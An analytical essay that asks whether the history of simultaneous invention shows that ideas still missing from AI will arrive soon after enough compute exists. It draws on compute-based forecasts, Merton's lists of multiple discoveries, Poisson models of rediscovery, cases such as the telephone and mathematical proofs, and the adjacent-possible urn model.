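# Simultaneous invention and ripeness as evidence on how long AI insights take to arrive

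## The argument from simultaneous invention to short delays

Simultaneous invention occurs when two or more people independently make the same invention or discovery. Sociologists of science call this a multiple, and they call a discovery with only one known maker a singleton. The telephone, the jet engine and the electrolytic process for smelting aluminium are familiar multiples. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) argue from such cases that if several people tend to reach an idea as soon as it becomes possible to do so, the ideas that AI still lacks should not take long to arrive.

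The lesson matters because many forecasts of advanced AI are based on computing power and do not estimate how long a new idea takes to arrive.

### How a compute-based forecast works

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A compute-based forecast predicts when AI will arrive based mainly on an estimate of when enough compute will be affordable.

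The best-known example is the "Biological Anchors" report that the researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020. Scott Alexander, who looked back on it in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, describes a simple calculation. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra estimated how fast the compute available to AI developers was growing. She then made several guesses at how much a human-level system would need, one of them based on the human brain, and worked out when supply would meet need. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so she counted effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If C is the effective compute available today, R the amount required and g the factor by which supply grows each year, the wait in years is

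t = log(R/C) / log(g).

A requirement one million times today's level, with supply growing tenfold a year, gives a wait of six years.

*A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (Matthew Barnett, Epoch AI, 2023) lists four inputs to such a forecast: the compute required to train transformative AI, the growth of spending on the largest training runs, the fall in the price of hardware for a given performance, and the pace of algorithmic progress. Transformative AI here means AI with extreme effects on the world, such as raising world output more than 30 per cent above its previous peak within a year.

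This model includes new ideas only in its fourth input, as a smooth rate that continues from the past. A smooth rate reasonably approximates a steady supply of small improvements, but not a single idea without which more compute does not help. If AI needs such an idea, the formula gives the date when the machines will be ready, and the forecast is too early by however many years after that date the idea arrives.

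*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* describes a "conceptual" view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. On this view, people will first build AGI by combining a set of ideas about intelligence as significant as gradient descent or universal computation, and many of these ideas have to come one after another. The paper holds, though not very firmly, that humanity does not yet have enough of them.

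A new idea can also make a compute-based forecast too late, by reducing the compute that the task requires. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made roughly this objection to Cotra. Looking back from 2026 in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judged that no such idea had yet arrived. He still thought Cotra's central date in the 2050s had proved too late, mainly because she had underestimated ordinary algorithmic progress. It remains unclear whether getting from present systems to the ones she forecast will require a new idea.

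### The argument step by step

Those who expect little trouble from missing ideas can argue as follows.

1. Two or more people have often found the same important idea independently and at nearly the same time.
2. They do so because ideas come soon after they are ripe. An idea is ripe when its prerequisites (earlier ideas, tools, data, compute) all exist, so that a competent team could find it and test it.
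3. The ideas that AI still lacks become ripe when compute and data suffice to test them.
4. Missing ideas will therefore turn up soon after the compute does, and they add little delay to a compute-based forecast.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the clearest recent statement of the first two steps in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company whose declared purpose is to fully automate the economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to join them. Because they have an interest in the essay's conclusion, the evidence deserves a careful look.

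Barnett and colleagues argue that technology forms a tree of dependencies that people discover rather than design. Nobody could have invented the telescope before lens-grinding existed, for example. They support this view with two observations. The first is that technologies appear soon after they become possible, often in several places. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April. Barnett and colleagues also cite the sociologist Robert Merton's claim that multiple independent discovery is the rule in science, and note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years after enough compute for it existed.

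They also observe that isolated societies converge. The Aztecs and the Spanish had both arrived at irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero and tax-collecting bureaucracies after more than 10,000 years apart. This may be good evidence that certain technologies eventually arrive, but the separation was so long that a forecaster can hardly use it to judge whether they take two years or two hundred.

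The third step needs its own support, and Barnett had offered some in his article for Epoch AI. In integer programming (a kind of optimisation), in programs that solve logic problems and in chess engines, better algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as better hardware. He thought this coincidence needed explaining, because if algorithmic progress came from pure theoretical insight, there would be no particular reason for it to match hardware progress. The match would make sense if some algorithms work well only on fast machines, or if trying out new algorithms takes a great deal of compute, because algorithmic progress would then depend on better hardware.

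Barnett called this conclusion speculative and recommended believing it only tentatively. That seems right, because the coincidence concerns the total gains from many improvements, most of them presumably small, over long periods. A rare idea that everything else has to wait for could arrive late without changing those totals much.

### Inevitable is not the same as soon

Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation will come whatever anyone does. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that people who put barriers in its way "only delay the inevitable". This conclusion needs much weaker evidence than step four does, because it would be true even if full automation arrived two centuries after it became possible.

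Their treatment of human cloning shows the difference. They admit that cloning looks like a counterexample, since scientists could have developed it and have not. They reply that only about one human generation has passed since it became feasible, which they think tells us little. This is a reasonable defence of inevitability, but a delay of one generation matters in a forecast of AI, where it is the difference between 2030 and 2055.

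Barnett's own forecasts show how much the two claims can differ. In May 2023 he thought transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years if nothing major got in the way. After allowing for regulation, other delays and errors in his model, he gave a median of 2045 and a 22 per cent chance that it would not arrive before 2100.

The essay's critics have mostly attacked inevitability. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago objected that the thesis is unfalsifiable, because whenever a technology hasn't appeared, its defenders can say it needs more time. He pointed to the peoples of Mesoamerica, who put wheels on toys but never on carts. Drago also has a stake in the debate, as he co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that wants AI to assist workers rather than replace them. His most relevant point here is about AI itself. Google chose to publish the design of the transformer, the type of neural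 network behind today's language models, and donors chose to fund OpenAI without expecting a return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. He uses this to argue against inevitability, but it is at least as relevant to speed, because if choices can bring a technology forward by decades, other choices could have delayed it.

In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller, a self-described technological determinist, grants that water runs downhill but points out that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. On this view, the speed and route of technological development matter even where the destination does not change. Barnett and colleagues can accept this, since they concede that people can cause delay. But a forecaster who uses their evidence still has to show that the delays are short.

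### Ripeness, lag and the gap between rivals

The lag is the time from when an idea became ripe to when someone found it and showed that it worked. It is easy to confuse with the gap between rivals, which is the time from the first discovery to a later independent one. Multiples give direct evidence of the gap, but the argument requires evidence of the lag.

The telephone shows that simultaneous invention may be weak evidence of how long an invention was delayed. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's patent application and Elisha Gray's caveat, a formal notice of an invention still in progress, reached the US Patent Office within hours of each other. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) traces what each man had done before that day.

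| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1861 | Philipp Reis, a German schoolmaster, builds a device to send music and voice by wire |
| 1872 | Western Union adopts a telegraph that carries two messages at once on one wire |
| Early 1874 | Gray finds that he can send musical tones by wire and thinks of sending the voice |
| January 1875 | Gray imitates vocal sounds with a simple transmitter, then returns to telegraphy |
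| July 1875 | Bell transmits vocal sounds, though not yet words |
| 14 February 1876 | Bell and Gray file on the same day |
| March 1876 | Bell hears speech through his instrument |

The rivals filed a few hours apart, but the lag runs from the date of ripeness to March 1876, and the filings don't show when ripeness began. It might be as early as the 1860s. A London maker had built a Reis transmitter by 1863, according to *Philipp Reis's telephone* (2018), and people who tried such instruments could recognise tunes. Words often came out garbled because, as *The Speaking Telegraph* (2017) explains, the transmitter only opened and closed the circuit and could not vary the strength of the current. Gray's old firm had already made and sold a remedy, the liquid rheostat, which varies a current by moving a metal rod up and down in a poorly conducting liquid, and he drew on that device for his telephone.

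The lag was about fifteen years if a competent experimenter could have joined these parts in the early 1860s, or a year or two if the work on musical tones in 1874 and 1875 was a necessary step. The same-day filing is compatible with either lag. The US Supreme Court held that neither the publications on Reis nor a French proposal of 1854 had described Bell's invention, but the ruling leaves open what others could have built.

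A simple model supports step two better than a list of coincidences does. Suppose inventors hit on a ripe idea at random, at a constant average rate of λ times a year. The average wait from ripeness to the first discovery is then 1/λ years, and so is the average wait from the first discovery to the second, provided that news of the first does not reach the other inventors. Under these assumptions, short gaps between discoveries suggest short lags between ripeness and the first discovery.

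The argument's weak assumption is that the rate of discovery is constant from the day the idea becomes ripe. If nobody looks for ten years and then several people start at once, the idea arrives more than ten years after it became ripe, but the discoveries may be only weeks apart. Something like this probably happened with the telephone. Hounshell shows that Bell and Gray both came to it while trying to build a telegraph that could carry many messages on one wire, which everyone in the trade could see was valuable after 1872. Their work was also not fully independent, since Bell sped up his when he heard of Gray's in the spring of 1874.

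Telegraph experts took little interest in transmitting the voice. A trade journal dismissed Reis's instrument as a scientific curiosity, and Gray wrote in October 1875 that a talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present". He had the main parts of the invention but put it aside for work that paid better. An idea can be ripe, and even partly worked out, while the people best placed to finish it are working on other things.

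### Three orders of arrival

A system that depends on a new idea can't appear until someone has found the idea and there is enough compute and data to test it. If T(idea) is the date when someone finds the idea and T(means) is the date when compute and data suffice, the missing idea adds a delay of T(idea) − T(means) to a compute-based forecast, or zero if the idea comes first.

Sometimes an idea comes before the technology it needs. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology at The Roots of Progress, gives the computer as an example. Inventors had strong reasons to want one and had completed working machines, but he argues that a practical computer could not have existed before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907, which eventually made such machines about a thousand times faster. An AI idea that comes before the compute it needs adds no time to the forecast, because it already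 exists when the compute arrives.

In other cases the idea follows soon after the means. Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), gives the aeroplane as an example. Engines with enough power for their weight appeared around 1880, powered flight became feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Tabarrok counts them as only just behind the earliest feasible date. That is fair by the standards of the history of technology, but the gap is about fifteen years, which would be most of the period that many AI forecasts cover. A forecaster who relies on prompt invention has to mean a delay measured in years or months.

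The remaining possibility is that the idea comes long after the means, and only this one adds a serious delay. Crawford, in The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, lists the bicycle, the cotton gin and the threshing machine among the inventions whose lateness has puzzled him. A single late idea in AI would push the forecast back by its full lag. Several could push it back further if they depend on one another. Four missing ideas with a lag of two years each would add two years if researchers can look for all of them at once, and eight if each becomes ripe only when someone has found the one before.

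## The lists of multiple discoveries and what they can show

The first two steps of the argument depend mainly on lists of multiple discoveries that sociologists compiled in the twentieth century. The lists contain hundreds of cases, enough for researchers to fit statistical models. One of these models appears to give the average wait for an idea.

### The list of 1922

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the Columbia University sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 multiples. According to Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010), a popular book on the direction of technological change, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for every parallel case they could find between 1420 and 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked,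 "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, regardless of who invents it, but that nobody can know this in advance. They could tell that the electric railway had been ripe because several people had built one. A forecaster can't apply that test to an idea that nobody has had yet.

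Two years later, the psychologist Floyd Allport examined the reasoning behind the list in *Social Change* (1924). In his summary of Ogburn's theory, the existing culture supplies the materials and concepts that an inventor draws on, which makes inventions possible and even inevitable. Those materials explain why an invention is possible, but a list of rival claimants doesn't show how long each invention took to arrive once it was ripe, because it doesn't give the date when it became ripe.

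### Merton and the missing rivals

Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues cite, went further in 1961 and argued that every discovery is in principle a multiple. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), which tests his theory on modern data, reports that his collection held 264 multiples. Merton thought that multiples were far more common than any such collection could show. In a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* reproduces, he called singletons the "residual cases, requiring special explanation", whereas historians had treated multiples as the oddity.

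Merton had some good evidence for this. The chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish made many discoveries that remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. Scientists also care about priority, and nobody hurries to publish a result that no one else could reach. John Hedley Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. Kelly adds the case of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who wrote that he had dropped a set of questions when he saw other authors taking the same line. A scientist who stops after learning of the first discovery never makes the second, so a would-be multiple enters the record as a singleton.

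However, this explanation can be given for any singleton. Merton himself called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", as Whitty (2014) notes in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*. Amy Ione's encyclopedia article *Multiple Discovery* describes critics who complain that the theory fails to account for discoveries made only once. Some of those do seem to have the kind of special explanation Merton wanted, because they were accidents. Simonton's *Creativity in Science* lists X-rays, penicillin and Teflon among the discoveries made by luck. But if an idea arrives only when someone stumbles on it, its prerequisites may have existed long before.

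Merton was more careful about timing than many who cite him. He held that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. The kind of ripeness a compute-based forecaster needs covers only the first condition. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) described the conditions as "still poorly identified" and admitted a large gap in the evidence. Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He warned that if funders supported fewer people, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

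Suppose n people are looking for a ripe idea and each has a small chance p of finding it in any year. The average wait is then about 1/(np) years. If p is 5 per cent, ten searchers will need about two years on average and a single searcher about twenty. Merton thought that other scientists would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them. In the formula above, a genius is someone with a very high p, and removing one from a small field could make the wait much longer.

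An informal experiment by Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics who studied problem solving, illustrates the second condition. Over lunch he asked eight applied mathematicians, one at a time, for a smooth function to fit some data that looked exponential at large values and linear at small ones. Five found one within minutes. Simonton reports that it was Max Planck's formula for black-body radiation, which won Planck a Nobel Prize. The mathematicians did not know where the problem came from, but because Simon gave it to them, they did not have to discover that it was worth solving.

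### Multiples as the work of chance

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that chance could produce counts like Merton's. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples get two or three hands, and more than a third get none.

The mathematics is that of the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. If each findable idea has on average m independent finders within some period, the share of ideas with exactly k finders is

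P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

Merton's list leaves out ideas with one discoverer or none, but the multiples are enough to estimate the Poisson mean, m. By the usual breakdown, 179 of his 264 cases had two discoverers and 51 had three. In a Poisson distribution, P(3)/P(2) equals m/3. Since 51/179 is 0.285, m is about 0.85, which determines the rest of the distribution.

| Independent finders | Share of findable ideas | Number of ideas implied | Merton's list |
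|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 490 | not recorded |
| One | 36% | 419 | not recorded |
| Two | 16% | 179 | 179 |
| Three | 4% | 51 | 51 |
| Four or more | 1% | 13 | 34 |

On these figures, nobody found 43 per cent of the available ideas within the period. Nearly two-thirds of the ideas that were found were singletons, meaning they were found only once. If the model is right, Merton was wrong to treat multiple discoveries as the rule and singletons as the exception, at least for completed discoveries.

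The psychologist Dean Simonton developed the model in the late 1970s. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, he reports that in 1978 the Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in Merton's counts and in those of Ogburn and Thomas. A year later he compared the spirit of the times, genius and chance as explanations of multiples. Using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he examined how the number of discoverers per multiple varied, both overall and within disciplines, and whether eminent people took part in more multiples or came first more often. Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the times. According to the publisher's account, his later book gives chance the main role, with logic, genius and the times helping or constraining it.

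Kelly uses Simonton's work to argue that inventions are inevitable. If the pattern of who found what is essentially random, he reasons, then individual inventors are close to interchangeable and the invention would have come anyway. Simonton himself concluded nearly the reverse in 1978. He thought discoveries were not probable enough to avoid "a large proportion of total failures", so progress was largely indeterminate.

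The counts support Simonton here. The value of m would have to be high for people to discover nearly every ripe idea within the period. If m were 5, they would miss fewer than one idea in a hundred, but triplets would outnumber doublets. Merton's list has more than three doublets for every triplet. Simonton also argued that the lists leave out many multiples, particularly those with few discoverers. Adding the missing doublets would lower the estimate of m and raise the estimated share of ideas that nobody found.

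### The same counts fit a short wait or a long one

An idea that nobody finds within the period may still be found later, so a forecaster needs to know how long the period is, which cannot be worked out from the counts. If the period lasts w years and an idea is discovered m times in it on average, discoveries come at a rate of m/w a year and the average wait for the first is w/m years. That wait is about 1.2 years if rivals have one year before word spreads and makes independent discovery impossible, and about 12 years if they have ten. Both lengths fit Merton's counts equally well, because changing w does not change any number in the table.

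Kelly reports from Simonton's data that the time between the first and last discovery in a multiple has shrunk over the centuries. Faster news would produce the same trend, so the dates don't establish that ideas now follow more quickly on their prerequisites. When a decade could pass before a researcher heard of a foreign discovery, someone could make it again nine years later and still count as independent. Once news travels in days, a second discovery must come very soon after the first to count.

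A second difficulty is that real researchers stop when they hear that a rival has succeeded, whereas in Price's model everyone reaches for an apple whether or not someone else has already picked it. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that such communication shapes the historical counts. If people keep looking until somebody finds the idea, and rivals then have w years before the news reaches them, the number of extra finders is Poisson with mean a, and the ratio of triplets to doublets is a/2. Merton's figures then give an a of about 0.57 and an average wait for the first discovery of about 1.75w years. In this version every idea is eventually found, including the 43 per cent that nobody finds in Price's model.

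The original model also treats all ideas as equally hard to find, and the bottom row of the table suggests they are not. The model predicts 13 cases with four or more discoverers, but Merton's list has 34. Li and colleagues found the same excess in Merton's cases and in three larger collections: 1,434 multiples that Simonton gathered over a decade, 880 from a database of protein structures, and 624 that they identified in journal articles with the help of a language model. All four had a long tail of discoveries with many finders, which a Poisson distribution doesn't produce. Simonton's good fit is compatible with this, since doublets and triplets make up most of any list and the model predicts those well.

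We would expect a long tail if some ideas are much easier to find than others. If m follows an exponential distribution across ideas, with many hard ideas and a few easy ones, the ratio of triplets to doublets implies an average m of only 0.40. The table compares waiting times under the three versions, taking w as one year. If w is ten years, the waits are ten times as long.

| Assumption | Ideas nobody finds within the period | Half of ideas wait longer than | One idea in ten waits longer than |
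|---|---|---|---|
| Equal difficulty, fixed period | 43% | 0.8 years | 2.7 years |
| Equal difficulty, search stops on news of success | does not apply | 1.2 years | 4 years |
| Unequal difficulty, fixed period | 72% | 2.5 years | 23 years |

All three reproduce Merton's ratio of triplets to doublets, so a list can look much the same whether late ideas are rare or common. The exponential distribution is only a convenient choice, and it predicts too few cases with four or more finders, so the real spread of difficulty may be wider.

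Simonton answered his critics with computer simulations in which ideas could run out, news of successes and failures could spread, and the chance of success could vary. Each version gave the same distribution of discoverers per multiple, so his chance model withstands the objections about communication and difficulty. But the versions gave different figures for the share of ideas that nobody finds, so his estimate of 43 per cent, the result most useful to a forecaster, does not hold up.

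Unequal difficulty also makes listed discoveries a poor guide to ideas that are still missing. In the third version, m averaged 0.85 for ideas that became doublets and 0.28 for ideas that nobody found, so the expected rate of discovery for the second group is about a third of that for the first. An idea that has been ripe for years but that nobody has found probably resembles the second group. This does not apply to an idea that becomes ripe only when more compute is available, because nobody has yet had a fair chance to find it.

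### What counts as the same discovery

In 1966 the economist Jacob Schmookler raised a different objection. He argued that the compilers had grouped distinct inventions together because they shared a general name. The steamboat is an obvious case to question, since a paddle-driven vessel may have little in common with another steamboat except steam power.

Kelly accepts much of this and builds it into his theory. He holds that the general form of an invention is inevitable in roughly the era when it appears, while the specific form depends on the inventor, the money and luck. He uses the example of the electric light bulb. A history of Edison's work names 23 people who made incandescent bulbs before him, with different filaments, wires, currents and bases. Kelly regards all these bulbs as attempts at one generic bulb that was certain to be invented. He also writes that once the supporting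 technologies exist, "the next adjacent technological step seems to emerge as if on cue".

The bulbs are weak support for that last claim. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) describes Edison's contribution as a bamboo fibre that worked better as a filament in a lamp that William Sawyer and Albon Man had already developed. The electric light arrived early if any glowing wire in a glass counts, but later if it has to be good enough for people to use. Most of the 23 earlier inventors tried to make a usable light and failed. A broad definition makes lags look short because it counts the first crude version as the arrival, whereas AI forecasts need the date of a version that works.

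Li and colleagues faced the same problem on a larger scale. They started with 12,564 papers that had at least 100 citations and scored highly on a "disruption index", which rises when later authors cite a paper without citing the work it was built on. They counted papers with the same most-cited reference as one multiple discovery. To support this, they showed that the most disruptive papers are in the same field as their most-cited reference 62 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for random pairs.

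That makes it likely that the papers concern related problems, but it falls well short of showing that their authors found the same thing independently. One of Li and colleagues' examples is the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick published in 1953 alongside a paper by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray evidence, so the two teams were not independent. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, though they add that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how breakthroughs happen and when, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

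There is also the matter of what the lists leave out. Ogburn, Thomas and Merton collected multiples, so their lists can't show what share of all discoveries are multiples. Lemley reads more into the record than this allows when he writes that Ogburn and Thomas found invention by a single person to be rare. They had not counted the singletons. Counts that begin with a whole field tend to be much lower: in structural biology, more than one team independently worked out only 2.9 per cent of proteins, as Clancy reports in *How common is independent discovery?*

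### Simultaneous proofs of old problems

Mathematics helps with some of the missing dates. A proof needs no special materials or machines, and its author usually states which earlier results it depends on, so we can often tell when at least one vital ingredient became available. In *Busses Come in Threes, Why Do Proofs Come in Twos?*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton (2011) was struck by how often two researchers independently solve an old problem at essentially the same time. He called it a mystery that this could happen after a problem had stayed open for decades, apparently without any communication between the two.

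Whitty suggests that an "unlocking idea" often explains the coincidence. Someone publishes a result that brings the problem within reach, and several people then solve it separately. The table gives his examples and the time between the unlocking result and the discoveries.

| Problem | Unlocking result | Independent discoveries | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem, on how prime numbers thin out | Riemann's paper, 1859 | Two proofs, 1896 | 37 |
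| Van der Waerden's conjecture on permanents, a quantity computed from a matrix | A weaker result, about 1960 | Two proofs, about 1980 | 20 |
| The Lagrange property for Moufang loops, a kind of algebraic structure | Kleidman's classification, 1987 | Three proofs, about 2003 | 16 |
| Small gaps between prime numbers | Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım, 2005 | Two advances, 2013 | 8 |

In every row, the rivals finished close together, but years after the unlocking result. The wait for van der Waerden's conjecture may have been longer. Both proofs used a geometric inequality from 1936 and 1937, ten years after the conjecture was posed. Whitty describes the proofs of the prime number theorem as inevitable after 1859, and perhaps they were, but they took another 37 years.

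These figures are upper limits on the lag, because mathematicians may have needed other tools that appeared in the meantime. They also come from a handful of famous problems, and an easier result that someone proved within a month would attract less attention from historians. Still, they show that a short gap between rivals can follow a long lag.

Kepler's work on tilings shows the difference even more clearly. In 1619 he classified the ways of covering a plane with regular polygons so that every corner looks alike. Whitty counts at least three rediscoveries: one in France in 1887, one by the Scottish mathematician Duncan Sommerville in 1905 and one by the Italian entomologist Alfredo Andreini in 1907. The last two could appear on a list of multiples with a gap of two years, but the problem had been ripe since 1619, when Kepler solved it. Three rediscoveries in 288 years is about one a century.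 This is a crude estimate of the rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone finds an idea without having heard of it. The rate is low partly because anyone who read Kepler had no need to repeat his work.

Sometimes people overlook an idea because they have no use for it. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects. Most of the theorem was already in an 1870 book by Camille Jordan, but mathematicians had overlooked his version for a century. The mathematician Peter Cameron, whom Whitty quotes, thinks the most likely reason is that the theorem was of little use before the project to classify the finite simple groups. Merton had noted that scientists often ignore a published finding until someone makes it again. He thought multiples were useful because a discovery that several people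 announce is harder to miss.

Other results take a long time because few people have the means to reach them. Whitty proposes that "big machinery", a body of theory so large that only a small circle can use it, makes simultaneous discovery less likely. In 1977 Fiorini and Wilson conjectured a property of certain graphs (networks of points and lines), and S. Fisk made the same conjecture at the same time. Tom Fowler, a doctoral student whose supervisor was a leading expert in the machinery the proof required, proved it 21 years later. Whitty thinks the chance of a second proof in the same year was remote. Similarly, if only a few teams can afford to test an AI idea, there are few effective searchers, however many people understand the problem.

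### Why rivals arrive together

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, used the record of multiples to attack the theory behind American patents. The law refuses to patent inventions that would have been obvious to ordinary workers in the field, on the reasoning that society need not reward someone for what others would have done anyway. Lemley argues that nearly every important invention was made independently by several people at about the same time, so applying this theory consistently would deny patents to most of them. He adds that between 90 and 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against people who developed the technology independently.

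The lawsuits are better evidence than a list of famous cases in one respect, because nobody chose them to illustrate simultaneous invention. But patent holders sue only when someone else is using the technology, so inventions with only one maker rarely reach court. The figures also don't show how long the technology had been possible before anyone made it.

Lemley's explanation of why rivals invent the same thing at about the same time is more useful for that question. One cause is a sudden change in what people want. If everyone starts to want online social networks, several companies will build them at once, even if they could have done so earlier. Another cause is a sudden change in what inventors can do. If batteries become much cheaper and last longer, several people will make portable versions of devices that had needed a wall socket. The gap between rivals can be short in both cases,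 but only the battery case is evidence of a short lag between an invention becoming possible and someone making it. Bell and Gray's telephone seems closer to the social network case, given how little telegraph companies had cared about carrying speech.

Lemley also thinks that patents may speed invention by starting races, because an inventor who fears that a rival will obtain the controlling patent works faster than one who merely hopes for a reward. He considers the historical support for this theory far from uniform and asks for more research before anyone changes the law to suit it. If he is right, a race makes the invention arrive sooner and rivals finish closer together, but it doesn't shorten the years before anyone thought the invention worth competing for.

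Cheaper compute is like the better battery. It lets researchers test ideas that they could not test before. When they already have a candidate in mind, several of them may succeed at almost the same time, soon after the compute arrives. Cheaper compute helps less with an idea that nobody has thought to try. How soon that idea arrives depends on how many people are looking, how hard it is to find, and whether their existing results point towards it.

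## The adjacent possible as a model of when ideas become reachable

The adjacent possible is everything one step away from what already exists. The term comes from biology, but writers on technology use it to explain simultaneous invention. When a new step becomes possible, everyone able to take it gets the chance at the same time. The idea explains well why some inventions could not have come earlier, but it is much less useful for estimating how soon they arrive once they are possible.

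### From molecules to inventions

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced the term "adjacent possible" in 1996, inspired by the work of Packard and Langton, according to *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023). In *Molecular autonomous agents* (2003), Kauffman explains it with a box that holds 1,000 kinds of organic molecule, which he calls the "actual". The adjacent possible contains every new kind of molecule that these could produce in a single reaction. Once such a molecule exists, it can take part in further reactions, which puts other new molecules one reaction away. Life on Earth, he writes, has expanded in this way from a few hundred kinds of organic molecule to trillions.

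Kauffman also shows how little of what is possible ever happens. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so there are 20^200, or about 10^260, possible proteins that are 200 links long. Chemists can make any one of them, but nearly all of them will never be made. Kauffman estimates that even if the universe had done nothing since the Big Bang except build such proteins, it would have had time for at most about 10^193 attempts.

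In *Where Good Ideas Come From* (2010), the popular science writer Steven Johnson applied the idea to invention. He imagines a house that grows as a visitor explores it. The visitor starts in a room with four doors, opens one, and finds a room with three new doors that could not be reached from the first, so there are now six doors to choose from instead of four. Johnson claims that each invention brings others within one step, and that inventors rarely succeed in skipping a step.

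He illustrates this with two calculating machines that Charles Babbage designed in nineteenth-century Britain. The Difference Engine, which was meant to produce mathematical tables, was within reach, and Per Georg Scheutz showed a working version in 1855. The Analytical Engine, a programmable computer that Babbage had mostly sketched out by 1837, was still out of reach. More than a century passed before anyone built a computer on that plan, and its builders had to rediscover many of Babbage's ideas.

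This kind of argument can easily become circular, by counting whatever somebody built as reachable and whatever failed as out of reach. Johnson does have a reason that doesn't depend on the outcome, which is that long programs would have been hopelessly slow on mechanical gears. Babbage himself expected his gears to take three minutes to multiply two twenty-digit numbers. A forecaster would need similar reasons for ideas that nobody has had yet, and Kauffman doubts that anyone can supply them. In his talk *The Adjacent Possible* (2003), he argues that nobody can list future innovations in advance, just as nobody 300 years ago was thinking of the Web.

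Kauffman treats speed as a separate question. In *Kauffman's Law* (2004), he proposed, though he was "very unsure" about it, that life advances into the adjacent possible as fast as it can sustain. He also wondered whether some law governs technology too. Even if his proposal holds for technology, it doesn't give the number of years an idea takes to arrive.

### The urn model

*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) turns Kauffman's idea into a mathematical model. An urn holds N₀ balls, each of a different colour, and a colour can stand for a word, a song or an invention. Each step follows three rules.

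1. Draw a ball at random and record its colour.
2. Put it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour.
3. If that colour has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a brand-new colour.

The second rule represents people's tendency to return to what they know. The third represents the growth of the adjacent possible. A colour that is in the urn but has never been drawn represents something people could reach but have not.

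Suppose an urn holds one red, one blue and one green ball, with ρ = 2 and ν = 1. If the first draw is red, the ball goes back with two more reds. Because red had not been drawn before, two balls of new colours also go in, say one yellow and one violet. The table shows the next three draws.

| Draw | Colour | Balls in the urn afterwards | Undrawn colours | Chance that the next draw is a new colour | Chance that the next draw is blue |
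|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3 | 3 | 100% | 33% |
| 1 | Red (new) | 7 | 4 | 57% | 14% |
| 2 | Red | 9 | 4 | 44% | 11% |
| 3 | Yellow (new) | 13 | 5 | 38% | 8% |
| 4 | Red | 15 | 5 | 33% | 7% |

If D different colours have come up in t draws, the urn holds N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt balls, and N₀ + νD of them have undrawn colours. The chance of a novelty on the next draw is the second number divided by the first. From this ratio, Tria and colleagues worked out how D grows over a long run:

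- if ν < ρ, D grows as t^(ν/ρ), so novelties become steadily rarer;
- if ν = ρ, D grows as t/log t;
- if ν > ρ, D grows in proportion to t.

In the example, ν/ρ is one half, so it eventually takes about four times as many draws to double the number of colours seen.

Tria and colleagues compared the model with four sets of records: words in books, songs and artists played on the music site Last.fm, contributors' first edits to Wikipedia pages, and tags on the bookmarking site del.icio.us. In all four, novelties grew as a power of t, with exponents from 0.45 for words to 0.78 for tags. The third rule is essential to this result. In an older urn model by Hoppe, a new colour does not bring in others, so the number of colours grows only logarithmically, as *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) explains.

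None of these records concerns inventions. A song that is new to a listener already exists and is easy to find. The records also include only the novelties that occurred, not the others that were possible. We can use them to confirm how fast novelties accumulate, but not to work out how long each one had been possible, a gap that also weakens the lists of multiples.

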